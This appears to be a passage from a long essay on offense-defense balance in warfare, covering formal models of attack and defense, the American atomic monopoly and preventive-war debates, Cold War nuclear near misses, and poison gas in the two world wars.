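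The balance for states can also differ from the balance for individuals. Ben Stewart, replying to Tabarrok, points to homemade bombs, which let terrorists do expensive damage cheaply. Another reader adds that rapid-fire guns have enormously increased the number of people a lone killer can shoot in a given time. The war-death series would not show either change, because Brecke tries to exclude criminal and interpersonal violence and any conflict with fewer than 32 deaths in a year. The series is therefore relevant to the general with the cable enzyme but has almost no data on the people the police chief worries about.

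### When both sides grow stronger

Tabarrok's evidence covers a period in which attackers and defenders both became vastly more capable. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of invasions and hacking, equal growth in both sides' capabilities helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

For hacking, they consider software with *N* flaws. The attacker puts in effort *A* and the defender effort *D*, in units that each uncover one flaw on average. The defender patches every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. The expected number is

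min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*.

Suppose there are 1,000 flaws, and each side finds each flaw independently with probability *p*. On average, the attacker finds 1000*p*(1 − *p*) flaws that the defender has not found and patched. This is 90 when *p* is 0.1, 250 at 0.5, 90 at 0.9, and about 10 at 0.99. At first both sides find so few flaws that they rarely find the same ones, so extra effort mostly gives the attacker more to use. Later the defender has found nearly all the flaws, and few are left for the attacker to use.

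The figure is the same at 0.1 and 0.9, so someone who looked only at those two moments would miss that the attacker had nearly three times as many flaws to use in between. A long flat record could likewise hide a dangerous period. Whether ten remaining flaws are tolerable depends on what an intruder can do with one.

The model leaves out the new flaws that programmers add with every update. In practice, defenders would have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. The model also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both used similar automated tools, they would find more of the same flaws, which would favor the defender.

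Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model works in much the same way. Suppose a front has ten points where an attacker might break through, and the defender, who doesn't know where the attack will come, spreads its forces evenly. Each defending soldier stops two attackers, and neither side gains by putting more than one unit of troops at a single point. With one unit on each side, the attacker sends its whole unit against a tenth of a unit, loses 0.2, and gets 0.8 through. With three units each, it attacks three points and gets a total of 1.2 through. With five units each, every point has half a unit defending it, which is enough to stop a full unit, so nobody gets through.

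The Normandy landings of 1944 depended on similar gaps. The Allies used deception to make the Germans spread their troops along the coast, then concentrated their attack on five beaches. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that with much larger forces on both sides, the Germans might have defended every plausible beach comfortably.

Missile defense probably never reaches that stage. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping its target, then on average two missiles out of ten get through, and twenty out of a hundred. The ship can't prevent this with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and destroy several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain. So the navy with the $10 billion carrier may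 be unable to buy the countermeasure that the price argument relies on.

### Two balances between two countries

Any two countries have at least two offense-defense balances, one for each direction of attack. Suppose a country on an open plain must spend $3 to conquer its mountainous neighbor for every $1 the neighbor spends on defense. The neighbor has built its army for attack and needs only $1 to conquer the plain for every $6 the plain spends on defense. The two balances are 3:1 and 1:6. Their product, which scholars call the compound balance, is 3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2, or 1:2. A result below 1:1 means that attack is the better use of money for both countries.

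Attack costs each country half as much as defense, even though the plain is at a disadvantage in both. If the neighbor spends $1 billion, the plain needs $3 billion to conquer it and $6 billion to keep it out. If the plain spends $6 billion, the neighbor needs $1 billion to conquer it and $2 billion to keep it out. Each country therefore has reason to fear that the other will move first.

Fortifying the plain until the second balance reaches 1:1 would raise the compound balance to 3:1, and both countries would then prefer to defend. The same fortifications could make a different conflict more dangerous. Suppose a third country has a contagious biological weapon but has never used it for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. Fortifications that sealed the border would remove that fear. A technology that favors the defender in one conflict can therefore favor the attacker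 in another, and a worldwide death rate combines the results of all conflicts.

The calculation treats attack and defense as alternatives. If every country needs both, as Tabarrok believes, a country on the plain has to pay for both, and which one is cheaper matters less to its decision.

### Great-power wars since 1648

Historians can check whether war becomes more common when attack has the advantage. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) infers the balance from the wars themselves. Long wars of attrition that barely move borders suggest that defense was stronger, while short wars with decisive battles suggest that attack was. He compares two periods using data from the political scientist Jack Levy.

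| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars between great powers | 20 (0.14 a year) | 4 (0.04 a year) |
| Wars involving at least one great power | 32 (0.22 a year) | 18 (0.18 a year) |
| Median length of those wars | 4 years | 0.8 years |
| Average great-power battle deaths in those wars | 152,070 | 38,620 |

In the earlier period, improved fortresses forced armies into one siege after another, and even a successful campaign might win only a small town on the frontier. Napoleon's mass armies, and later the railways, made quick and complete victories possible. Wars between great powers became less than a third as frequent, although by the usual theory they should have become more frequent.

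Fearon's explanation is that easy conquest should make leaders cautious. Suppose a ruler values territory by the square root of the share of the region held, so that losing everything hurts more than gaining everything pleases. If war ends in total victory or total defeat with equal chances, its expected value is ½√1 + ½√0 = 0.5. The ruler would accept a peaceful settlement that gave 25 percent of the region, since √0.25 is also 0.5. If a stalemate with half the region is equally likely as a third outcome, the expected value rises to about 0.57, and the ruler holds out for at least 32 percent. The greater danger of all-or-nothing war therefore leaves two such rulers more room for a deal. They can agree on any division between 25 and 75 percent, but only on one between 32 and 68 percent when a draw is possible.

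Some of the history fits. Between 1648 and the French Revolution, no great-power monarch lost the throne after a war. Fearon cites figures for 1815 to 1975 in which 44 percent of regimes that started and lost a war fell violently during the war or within three years of its end. But four wars are a small sample, and the French Revolution changed politics as well as armies by forcing kings to justify their wars to the public.

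Fearon also reports evidence for the usual theory. Nuclear weapons, which make conquest almost impossible, have coincided with peace between the great powers. Distance also protects defenders, and 59 of the 67 interstate wars since 1815 were between countries that shared a border or had less than 150 miles of water between them. He concludes that, apart from nuclear weapons, military technology generally matters less than other causes of war.

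His figures help explain how a death rate can stay flat while war changes greatly. Great powers fought each other about 18 times a century before 1800 and about 5 times a century after Napoleon. But the five great-power wars of the twentieth century killed an average of 4.3 million great-power soldiers each, compared with 228,000 in 1648–1789. Fewer wars lower the average death rate, and bigger wars raise it. A person who expects ruin will care much more about the size of the biggest wars.

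### When a stronger offense leaves states better off

Even if technology shifts the balance toward attack, the states involved aren't always worse off. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two equal states that choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. They find that welfare is highest when defense is very strong, lowest in the middle, and somewhat higher again when attack is very strong.

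When defense is very strong, a small army is enough to deter an attack, and people can spend their money on other things. As attack becomes easier, each state needs more arms to keep the peace, and past some point no amount is enough. Wars are worst when neither attack nor defense has an edge, because an extra soldier then makes the most difference and so both states arm heavily. If attack grows stronger still, striking first matters more than having a bigger army, so states arm less and wars end sooner, leaving the winner with no rival and no need for an army.

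The basic version of the model shows why an expensive peace can lead to war. Each state has resources of 1 per period and spends *a* on arms. The two share disputed goods worth *v*, and each multiplies the value of each later period by *δ*, a number below 1. Permanent peace is worth

(1 − *a* + *v*/2) / (1 − *δ*)

to each state. A war that a state wins with probability *p* is worth

1 − *a* + *p* × [*v* − *c* + *δ*(1 + *l*)] / (1 − *δ*),

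where *c* is the cost of war, spread over all later periods, and *l* is the value of the loser's territory. The loser gets nothing more. Take *δ* = 0.9, *v* = 0.2, *c* = 0.3 and *l* = 0.5 as made-up values. If arms cost 0.1 per period, peace is worth 10, and attacking pays only if the chance of winning is above 73 percent. If arms cost 0.3, peace is worth 8, and a 59 percent chance is enough. The state is partly fighting to be rid of the arms bill.

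Bressler and colleagues see this pattern in Japan, where warlords fought for more than a century until better organization and new weapons let three successive leaders unify the country. The peaceful Edo period followed, from 1600 to 1868. In China, the state of Qin ended some 250 years of war between rival kingdoms in a nine-year campaign.

They urge caution, partly because leaders often expect a quick victory and get a long war, as Germany did when it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq did when it invaded Iran in 1980. States that can unite by agreement also get the benefits of union without a war. The model averages welfare over two states that don't know which of them will win, so the average can rise even if the loser is worse off, as the kingdoms Qin destroyed were. The model also assumes that a stronger offense lets states conquer in less time and with fewer resources. A weapon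 that makes it easier to kill people but not to take and govern their land would bring the dangers of a strong offense without saving time or resources.

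## The American atomic monopoly and what followed

The atomic bomb made it much easier to kill people, but not to conquer territory. Only the United States had the bomb from July 1945 until August 1949, and that period is about as fair a test as history offers of the winner's version of the decisive-discovery view. The monopoly didn't let the Americans dictate terms to the Soviet Union. Communist governments took control of most of eastern Europe in those years, and in June 1948 Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin.

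The lesson of the American monopoly depends on why the United States didn't start a war while it had the advantage. If it couldn't have won with the bombs it had, the discovery alone was never decisive. If it could have won and chose not to try, the world was relying on American restraint, and another country with a similar lead might behave differently.

### Few bombs and fewer crews

The United States had very few bombs for most of the monopoly, according to the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*.

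| Year | Bombs in the US stockpile | Combined yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 |

The hydrogen bomb tested in Castle Bravo in 1954 was more than three times as powerful as the whole 1949 stockpile. The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* from NRDC, an American environmental group, gives higher counts, such as 32 bombs for 1947 and 110 for 1948, but it also shows that the stockpile grew slowly at first.

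Even these numbers overstate American strength, because the bombs in the stockpile were stored as parts. On April 3, 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had just taken over the bomb program from the Army, brought President Truman a short report. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the report left the number of bombs blank, and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, told Truman the figure aloud. Truman then read that none of the bombs was assembled. The civilian teams who used to assemble them had broken up, and the soldiers replacing them hadn't finished their training. The reactors that made the plutonium were also in poor condition. The 1947 stockpile was 3 percent of the roughly 400 bombs that, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), military planners thought they would need to defeat the Soviet Union.

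Aircraft were also scarce. The Air Force had modified 46 B-29 bombers to carry atomic bombs by the end of the war, but only 23 were still operational at the end of 1946. The first bomber with intercontinental range, the B-36, arrived in 1948, and the Air Force didn't fully deploy it until 1951. Until then an attack depended on bases in other countries.

### What an attack would have achieved

In October 1948 the secretary of defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, what their planned atomic attack would do to the Soviet Union. The plan was to bomb 70 urban areas in about 30 days. The following May, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million and temporarily reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent.

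They didn't expect the Soviet Union to surrender. They thought the bombing would confirm Soviet propaganda for most people and make them more willing to fight. They also thought it would not seriously impair the Red Army's ability to advance quickly into western Europe and the Middle East, although fuel shortages would slow the army later. The Soviet Union had lost some 27 million people in the Second World War, ten times as many as the plan would have killed, and had gone on fighting.

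This forecast was optimistic about the bombing in one respect, since the committee had instructions to assume that every bomb would reach its target. If half the bombers had failed to get through and the damage had fallen in proportion, Soviet industry would have lost only 15 to 20 percent of its capacity. But the Joint Chiefs thought damage to the oil industry would be much worse than average and recovery would be slow. They also called the psychological conclusions informed opinion on a controversial matter, which is fair, as nobody had ever bombed a country in this way.

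Harmon and colleagues still wanted the military to be ready to use the bomb early in any war. They considered it the only means of doing serious damage quickly, and expected it to save many Allied lives if armies followed up the attack. The committee had two members each from the Army, Navy and Air Force, which were competing for money at the time, so its agreement that the bomb was valuable but insufficient is somewhat more credible.

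### The argument for striking first

Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before the monopoly ended. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) quotes a note Truman wrote to himself in June 1946 about getting plenty of atomic bombs and dropping one on Stalin. The note reads more like anger than policy, but historians have found that senior officials seriously considered a preventive war, one fought to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

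The mathematician John von Neumann made the case for preventive war most bluntly. He was confident that spies had already given Moscow much of the bomb's design, and he believed that once the Soviet Union had an arsenal, a far more destructive war was bound to follow, so it was better to fight immediately. Suppose a preventive war would kill 10 million people and a later nuclear war 200 million. If attacking were certain to prevent the later war, it would save lives on average whenever the chance of that war without an attack was above 5 percent. If attacking had only an even chance of preventing it, the threshold would be 10 percent.

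These low thresholds explain why the argument tempted intelligent people. But the chance of a second war and the claim that attacking would prevent it are both guesses, while the deaths in the first war are certain. The bombing might even have made the second war more likely if it had left the Soviet government in power and angrier, as Harmon's committee expected.

In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons was enough for a decisive strategic advantage, though he guesses that two years would not have been. He also points out how quickly the bomb became cheaper than conventional firebombing. On his figures, firebombing cost about $10,000 per death and an atomic bomb killed about 100,000 people, so one bomb killed as many people as $1 billion of firebombing. The Manhattan Project, which cost $2 billion, would therefore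 roughly break even with two bombs. He thinks that by 1950, when there were more than 100 bombs in stock, they were about ten times cheaper than firebombing. He offers this as a rough understanding and asks readers to correct it.

Several readers disagreed with Christiano. One argued that slow propeller bombers would have struggled against the new jet fighters, and another that the Americans didn't know where many of the secret Soviet atomic plants were. A third doubted that the bomb was special, since a free four-year lead in fighters or tanks would also have changed the outcome of the Second World War. Another reader defended Christiano, noting that a single atomic bomber that got through could cripple a city, which had previously taken a whole bombing campaign.

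The objections are strong for the first three years, because the United States could not have dominated the world with thirteen unassembled bombs. The objections are weaker for 1949. The stockpile had more than tripled in a year, and the real question was whether the United States could have stopped the Soviet bomb program with consequences it would accept.

### Could not and would not

Truman's reluctance to use atomic bombs again is well documented. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) describes a spring 1948 meeting at which he said of them, "I certainly don't want to have to use them again, ever." That July, a few weeks into the Berlin blockade, the secretary of defense asked him to hand the bombs over to the military. Truman replied that the bomb wasn't a military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people, and two days later he refused the request. Much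 of this account comes from the diary of Lilienthal, who opposed the request and may have remembered most vividly what he agreed with, but the refusal itself is on record.

In September 1948 Truman tacitly approved a policy that left it to the president to decide whether to use atomic weapons if war came. He told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to make that decision, but would if necessary. His reluctance is therefore stronger evidence that he would not have started a preventive war than that he would not have used the bomb to defend Europe.

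The two explanations are hard to separate because the Americans were weak partly by choice. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* recounts that the army shrank from more than eight million men to fewer than two million in nine months, while Congress demanded deep cuts in military spending. When the government decided to rearm after 1949, it greatly strengthened its forces in about two years. Bas and Coe note that it could have done the same in 1946–48. The failing reactors and the lack of assembly teams would have taken time to fix however much the government spent, but a president determined to exploit the monopoly would have started on them in 1945.

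In 1947 the United States could not have won a war quickly, whatever Truman wanted. By 1949 it was closer to being able to, but Truman did not want to try. The version of the decisive-discovery argument in which the holder wins requires a holder who is both prepared and willing. Preparing for conquest takes years of spending, which voters have to accept before there is any war.

### When a monopoly is worth fighting for

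Bas and Coe suggest that Washington also waited because it thought it had more time. In their model, state A has a new weapon and state B is trying to get it. In each period they divide something worth 1. A's chance of winning a war is *p*₁ while only A has the weapon and *p*₂ once both do. The winner of a war takes everything from then on, and the war reduces the two sides' payoffs by *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ in every period. B has a chance *λ* of getting the weapon in each period, and *δ* discounts later periods as in Bressler's model.

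B can try to buy peace by giving A a larger share, up to the whole of it. But it can't credibly promise to go on doing so once it is armed, so A may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage. It attacks if

*p*₁ − *c*ₐ + *K*(*p*₁ − *p*₂) > 1 + *K*(*c*ₐ + *c*ᵦ), where *K* = *δλ*/(1 − *δ*).

This example uses made-up values of *p*₁ = 0.9, *p*₂ = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.9, costs of 0.1 for each side, and periods of one year. If B has a 5 percent chance of getting the weapon each year, *K* is 0.45, the left side is 0.98 and the right side is 1.09, so A keeps the peace. If the chance is 30 percent, *K* is 2.7, the left side is 1.88 and the right side is 1.54, so A attacks. The threshold for attacking is a chance of about 11 percent a year.

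War is therefore more likely when the expected shift in power is probable, large and durable. Size matters because if B's bomb would lower A's chance of winning only from 0.9 to 0.7, the shift of 0.2 would be no bigger than the combined costs of war, and A would never attack, however soon the bomb was coming. Durability matters because A has less to fear from a disadvantage that another invention may soon reverse.

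Both of the usual explanations for American restraint fit into this condition. Harmon's pessimism means a lower *p*₁. With *p*₁ at 0.7 and the other values as before, A again never attacks. Moral objections raise *c*ₐ, as does the Red Army's ability to overrun western Europe in retaliation.

In practice the chance of a rival's success rises as its scientists make progress, so A does best to put off war until the rival is close to succeeding. In the late 1940s, American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union would most likely test a bomb by 1953 and considered a test in 1951 or 1952 unlikely. If they had put the chance at 5 percent a year, waiting would have been sensible in the example, but the United States would still have had a 19 percent chance of losing its monopoly within four years. Bas and Coe think this is roughly what happened, and that the Soviet Union got lucky.

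This also gives the rival, B, a reason to keep its program secret. If A could watch every step, it would attack just before B's success became certain. Secrecy makes this less likely because, when A sees nothing, no single year looks urgent enough to justify a war.

In the model, war can begin even before either side has the weapon, if one side expects to do badly once it arrives. Bas and Coe apply this to the Six-Day War of 1967, when both Israel and Egypt had nuclear programs. Some historians think Israel attacked partly because it expected an Egyptian strike on its reactor at Dimona. Others dispute that account, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the model than as evidence for it.

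The model assumes that a war settles the matter permanently, but American planners didn't believe an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would do that. The model also can't show why the United States held back. Bas and Coe accept that, until 1949, a government that thought war wasn't worth the losses would have behaved in much the same way as one that thought it had time.

### The failed attempt to share control

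International control of atomic energy was another way to end the monopoly without an arms race. In March 1946 consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer drafted a plan for it, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. They compared America's position under such a plan with its position some years later if every country developed atomic energy on its own. The American envoy Bernard Baruch presented a revised version at the United Nations in June. Under his version, an international authority would manage the dangerous parts of the industry, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

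A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required Stalin to let inspectors in while the Americans still had the bomb, and Gromyko's would have required Truman to give up the bomb before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

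The talks had failed by the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two powers distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 the American government had given up what hope it had. Still, influential people in the only atomic power seriously considered giving up the monopoly, a possibility that neither the general's plan for the cable enzyme nor von Neumann's argument allows for.

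### The Soviet test

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, and the Americans detected it in September. Soviet leaders had delayed the test until they had enough material for more bombs, because a country with one proven bomb and nothing in reserve would have been a tempting target.

Spies helped the Soviet Union build its first bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy. But the spies' contribution is easy to overstate. One of Christiano's readers points out that the most valuable secret was that a bomb would work at all, and the Americans revealed that at Hiroshima. Even with the design, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors to make plutonium, and train thousands of people.

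Even a little time saved may have mattered a lot, however. If the spies brought the test forward by two years, then without them the monopoly would have lasted until 1951, when the American stockpile reached 438 bombs and passed the 400 that planners had once thought necessary. Washington also didn't know how much the spies had stolen, so its forecasts put the Soviet test too late, an error that favored peace in the model.

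Bas and Coe see a change in Soviet behavior after the first Soviet atomic test. Moscow had previously avoided provoking the Americans to the point of war, but in 1950 it approved North Korea's invasion of the South. The Berlin blockade fits this account poorly, because it was a serious provocation during the American monopoly. At most, the monopoly limited how far Stalin would go.

### How retaliation became secure

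The first Soviet test did not by itself create a balance, because the United States kept a large lead. The American stockpile grew from 170 bombs in 1949 to 2,422 in 1955 and 18,638 in 1960, and the average yield rose from about 25 kilotons to 1,100 as hydrogen bombs entered service. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had few bombers that could reach American cities. The United States may well have been closer to a decisive advantage in the mid-1950s than during its monopoly. Losing a monopoly matters less if the first holder is still far ahead in production and delivery.

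This advantage ended when it became difficult to destroy the other side's weapons before it could fire them. If a country keeps 200 bombers at ten airfields, ten well-placed bombs may destroy them all. In the early 1960s the United States began putting missiles in submarines and in scattered concrete silos, and the Soviet Union followed. Suppose a country has 20 submarines with 16 missiles each, and its enemy has an 80 percent chance of finding and sinking each one in time. On average four submarines survive, with 64 missiles, and the chance that none survives is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent.

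By the mid-1960s neither superpower could expect to strike first and escape terrible retaliation. This was the balance Brodie had hoped for in 1946, but it took nearly twenty years to build and depended on inventions he couldn't have counted on. The balance also depends on the submarines staying hidden. If a new sensor made all of them easy to find at once, their chances of survival would no longer be independent, and the calculation would fail.

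Once retaliation is secure, more warheads add little, and Zaidi and Dafoe describe the strategic value of nuclear weapons as reaching a plateau. The superpowers were slow to act on this. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967 (Department of Energy, 2017) and had fallen by 88 percent, to 3,748, by September 2023 (Department of Energy, 2024). Deterrence survived the cuts, which suggests that it had never required most of the warheads.

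### Near misses

The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, but several incidents came close to starting one. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm.

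People who consider the system stable think its safeguards worked. In 1979, officers checked the radars and satellites and found no missiles. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Secure retaliation also helps, because a government that knows its submarines will survive can wait for better evidence. One of Christiano's readers adds that both sides had reasons to appear quick to retaliate and to hide the precautions that restrained them, so the known record may overstate the danger.

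Others attribute these outcomes to luck. Arkhipov happened to be on that submarine rather than another of those sent to Cuba. Petrov's alarm came in a tense year but not in the middle of a crisis, when his superiors might have expected an attack. The satellites might also have shown 500 missiles instead of five, and his reasoning would then have suggested a real attack.

The two sides mostly agree on what happened and disagree about what might have happened next. If there were five serious incidents and each had a 1 percent chance of leading to war, the chance of getting through all five was 95 percent. If each had a 10 percent chance, it was 59 percent. Survival was the more likely outcome in both cases, so it is only weak evidence for either estimate. The details of each incident are more useful. They suggest that the system was stable against deliberate attack, since submarines remove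 the reason to strike first, but much less stable against mistakes, such as a frightened captain firing a torpedo.

The answer also affects how von Neumann's support for preventive war looks in hindsight. Another of Christiano's readers argues that von Neumann was right if the Cold War had a 90 percent chance of ending in total nuclear war, and "totally nuts" if deterrence was bound to hold. Calling him right also assumes that a preventive war would have worked.

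### Would more nuclear states be safer?

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that the slow spread of nuclear weapons could make the world safer, because the mutual fear that may have kept two superpowers at peace might do the same for other states. Like Brodie, he thought a fair chance of retaliation was enough to deter an attack, so a state needs only a few bombs that might survive one. He expected leaders of poor or unstable countries to be careful too, because they want to stay alive and in power like anyone else.

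Scott Sagan answered Waltz in a book they wrote together, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Waltz treats a state as a single sensible decision-maker, but the people who handle the weapons belong to organizations with their own habits and interests. Officers tend to favor preventive war more than civilians do, as some American officers did in the early years. Armed forces may also leave their weapons vulnerable to attack or hide embarrassing accidents. In Sagan's view, new nuclear states with weak civilian control would repeat the superpowers' mistakes, with less money for safeguards and, where rivals are neighbors, only minutes of warning.

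Waltz and Sagan could both cite India and Pakistan as evidence. The two countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and a year later they fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir after Pakistani troops crossed the line between the two armies. Waltz could point out that the fighting stayed small and neither side used its bombs. Sagan could reply that nuclear weapons had failed to prevent the war, and that Pakistani officers may have risked it because they thought the bomb would protect them. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan didn't retaliate, but Sagan had warned about this kind of accident.

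Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have them within about a decade. Nine states form 36 pairs, up from one in 1949, although most pairs have no serious quarrel.

Waltz's hope has never been fully tested, because governments worked hard to stop the spread that he was willing to accept. They could do this largely because plutonium and enriched uranium are made in large, conspicuous plants, which Bostrom's easy bomb would not have needed.

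## Poison gas in two world wars

Poison gas spread much faster than the atomic bomb. Germany surprised the Allies with chlorine in April 1915, and the British used it against the Germans five months later. In the Second World War, Germany's advantage was much bigger because it had nerve agents the Allies didn't know existed, but it never used them on the battlefield. The equilibrium view relies on countermeasures, which the first war tested, and on fear of retaliation, which the second tested.

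### The attack at Ypres

On April 22, 1915, German troops near the Belgian town of Ypres released chlorine along 6 kilometers of front and let the wind carry it into the Allied trenches. The chemist Fritz Haber, whose earlier work is still used to make the world's fertilizer, had proposed and directed the attack. The soldiers in the path of the cloud had no protection, and many panicked. The Germans captured more than 1,800 men and about 50 guns. The British eventually withdrew to a line three miles closer to Ypres, and the Germans held the ground for two and a half years.

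The Germans got no further because they hadn't planned to. Their commander, Erich von Falkenhayn, mainly wanted a distraction while he moved troops to the Eastern Front, and he later admitted that the reserves needed to exploit the surprise weren't ready. When the Germans released a second cloud two days later, Canadian troops with improvised protection lost only a little ground. Four more gas attacks in May also failed to break the line. If fresh divisions had been waiting behind the first cloud, the Germans might have taken Ypres, though it is hard to see how that alone would have won the war.

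Some Germans expected the enemy to use gas too. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria worried that the prevailing wind blew from the west, toward the German trenches. Rudolf Binding, a German officer, wrote in his diary that the whole world would rage about the gas and then imitate it.

### Masks before retaliation

Harold Hartley, a British general and chemist, later claimed that British troops were protected within three weeks. His claim is generous, because the first masks, issued in May, gave only limited protection, and some soldiers complained that the gas still nearly choked them. In June the army issued 2.5 million cloth hoods that worked much better. The army therefore took about three weeks to supply a poor mask and at most ten weeks to supply a decent one.

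The Allies first replied with chlorine at Loos on September 25, 156 days after Ypres. By then, British troops had been able to largely withstand the gas for at least twelve weeks, so Germany's monopoly lasted longer than its enemies needed to adapt.

The British also failed to win a victory with gas. Douglas Haig, who commanded the British First Army at Loos, expected decisive results from it and didn't want to attack without it. On the day of the attack there was almost no wind, and in places the gas hung around the British trenches. In three days it injured 2,639 British soldiers and killed seven. The army suffered 59,000 casualties in three weeks without breaking through.

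After that, defenders sometimes prepared for a new gas before it was used against them. British troops already had a new hood when the Germans attacked them with phosgene, a deadlier gas, in December 1915 (1914-1918-online, *Gas Warfare*, 2016).

Mustard gas broke this pattern. The Germans first used it on July 12, 1917, again near Ypres. It burns the skin through clothing and lingers on the ground for days, so a mask prevents most deaths but not most injuries. In three weeks the British had 14,276 gas casualties, more than in all the earlier gas attacks of the war. Historians date the first French use of mustard gas to March or June 1918, so the German monopoly lasted between 8 and 11 months. The British first used it that September. No army had a satisfactory defense when the war ended, 16 months after the first attack.

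In mid-1917, Haber warned the German high command that Germany had to win within a year, because its position would be hopeless once the Allies had the same weapons (Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues, *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare*, 2017). He was about right on the timing. Germany hadn't won by the time the Allies began to use mustard gas, and it couldn't give its soldiers protective suits or even enough clean uniforms. Anyone who introduces a weapon without a defense against it is relying on a quick victory.

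Historians still argue about how much gas achieved in the First World War, though neither side thinks it decided the outcome. L. F. Haber, son of the chemist Fritz Haber, called it a failure that complicated the war without changing it. Others reply that every major army on the Western Front kept using more of it, and that soldiers who have to wear masks for hours fight badly.

### Who died

L. F. Haber's totals, which 1914-1918-online reproduces, cover only the four armies with dependable records. He counts 496,000 soldiers killed or wounded by gas, of whom 186,000 were British, 130,000 French, 107,000 German and 73,000 American. For the whole war, the medical article *Trauma-toxicology* gives about 90,000 deaths and 1.3 million other casualties, so roughly one victim in fifteen died.

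Gas was much more dangerous to some armies than to others. By January 1917 every British soldier had a good respirator, and from July 1917 until the end of the war only about 1.2 percent of the gas casualties who reached British medical stations died. The Russian army was short of masks for much of the war, partly because its bureaucracy was slow and corrupt. One Russian chemist said the first large German attack poisoned seven or eight thousand men in a single night and killed most of them. Russia took more than a year to retaliate with gas, and all the casualties in its second gas attack were Russian. Spartacus Educational's *Poison Gases in the First World War* attributes 56,000 of the war's 91,198 gas deaths, about 60 percent, to Russia. Historians dispute the Russian figures, but not that Russia suffered badly. How long a defender takes to adapt evidently depends on its factories and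 officials as much as on the weapon.

### The monopoly Hitler doubted

By the middle of the Second World War, Germany had tabun and sarin, nerve agents far deadlier than the gases of 1915–18. Hot Air's *Riddle of why Hitler didn't use sarin gas remains unsolved* (2017) quotes a US Army medical textbook's claim that nerve agent attacks "might have altered the outcome" of the war. Army doctors have more expertise in the medical effects of these weapons than in their strategic effects, but the danger was real, and the Allies did not know the weapons existed.

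Hitler may not have known how far ahead Germany was. Otto Ambros, a director of the chemical company IG Farben, testified at Nuremberg about a conference with him. In the transcript published by the Mazal Library, Ambros says that Hitler claimed a German monopoly on tabun, and that he told Hitler other countries probably knew about it too. A further page of the testimony, on the history site PHDN, dates the conference to May 1943. By another account, Ambros pointed out that Allied scientists had stopped publishing on related chemicals, which suggested secret work.

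Ambros was on trial and had reason to present himself as the man who talked Hitler out of using gas. The chemist Frank Dinan doubts that he was honest with Hitler either. According to HistoryNet, Dinan searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no mention of tabun, and he argues that Ambros must have known the company's patent was secret. Whether Ambros lied or guessed wrong, Germany's monopoly was much less useful to Hitler if he doubted it existed. The error made an attack less likely, as did a different one by the American government, which overestimated in the late 1940s how long its monopoly on the atomic bomb would last.

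The mistake about tabun may not have mattered much, because the Allies could have retaliated with other gases. According to the University of Texas' *The Military Conflict*, they had plenty of chlorine, phosgene and mustard gas. By 1943 they also had enough bombers to drop them on German cities. The German army was vulnerable too, since it relied on horses to carry supplies. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, said after the war that no gas mask would fit the horses.

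### Retaliation, doctrine and law

Fear of retaliation is a good explanation for German restraint after 1943, when Germany was losing and had much more to fear from using gas, but a weaker one for the early years, when it was winning. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, adds that many of the newest agents weren't ready when the war began, that raw materials were running short, and that early victories made gas seem unnecessary.

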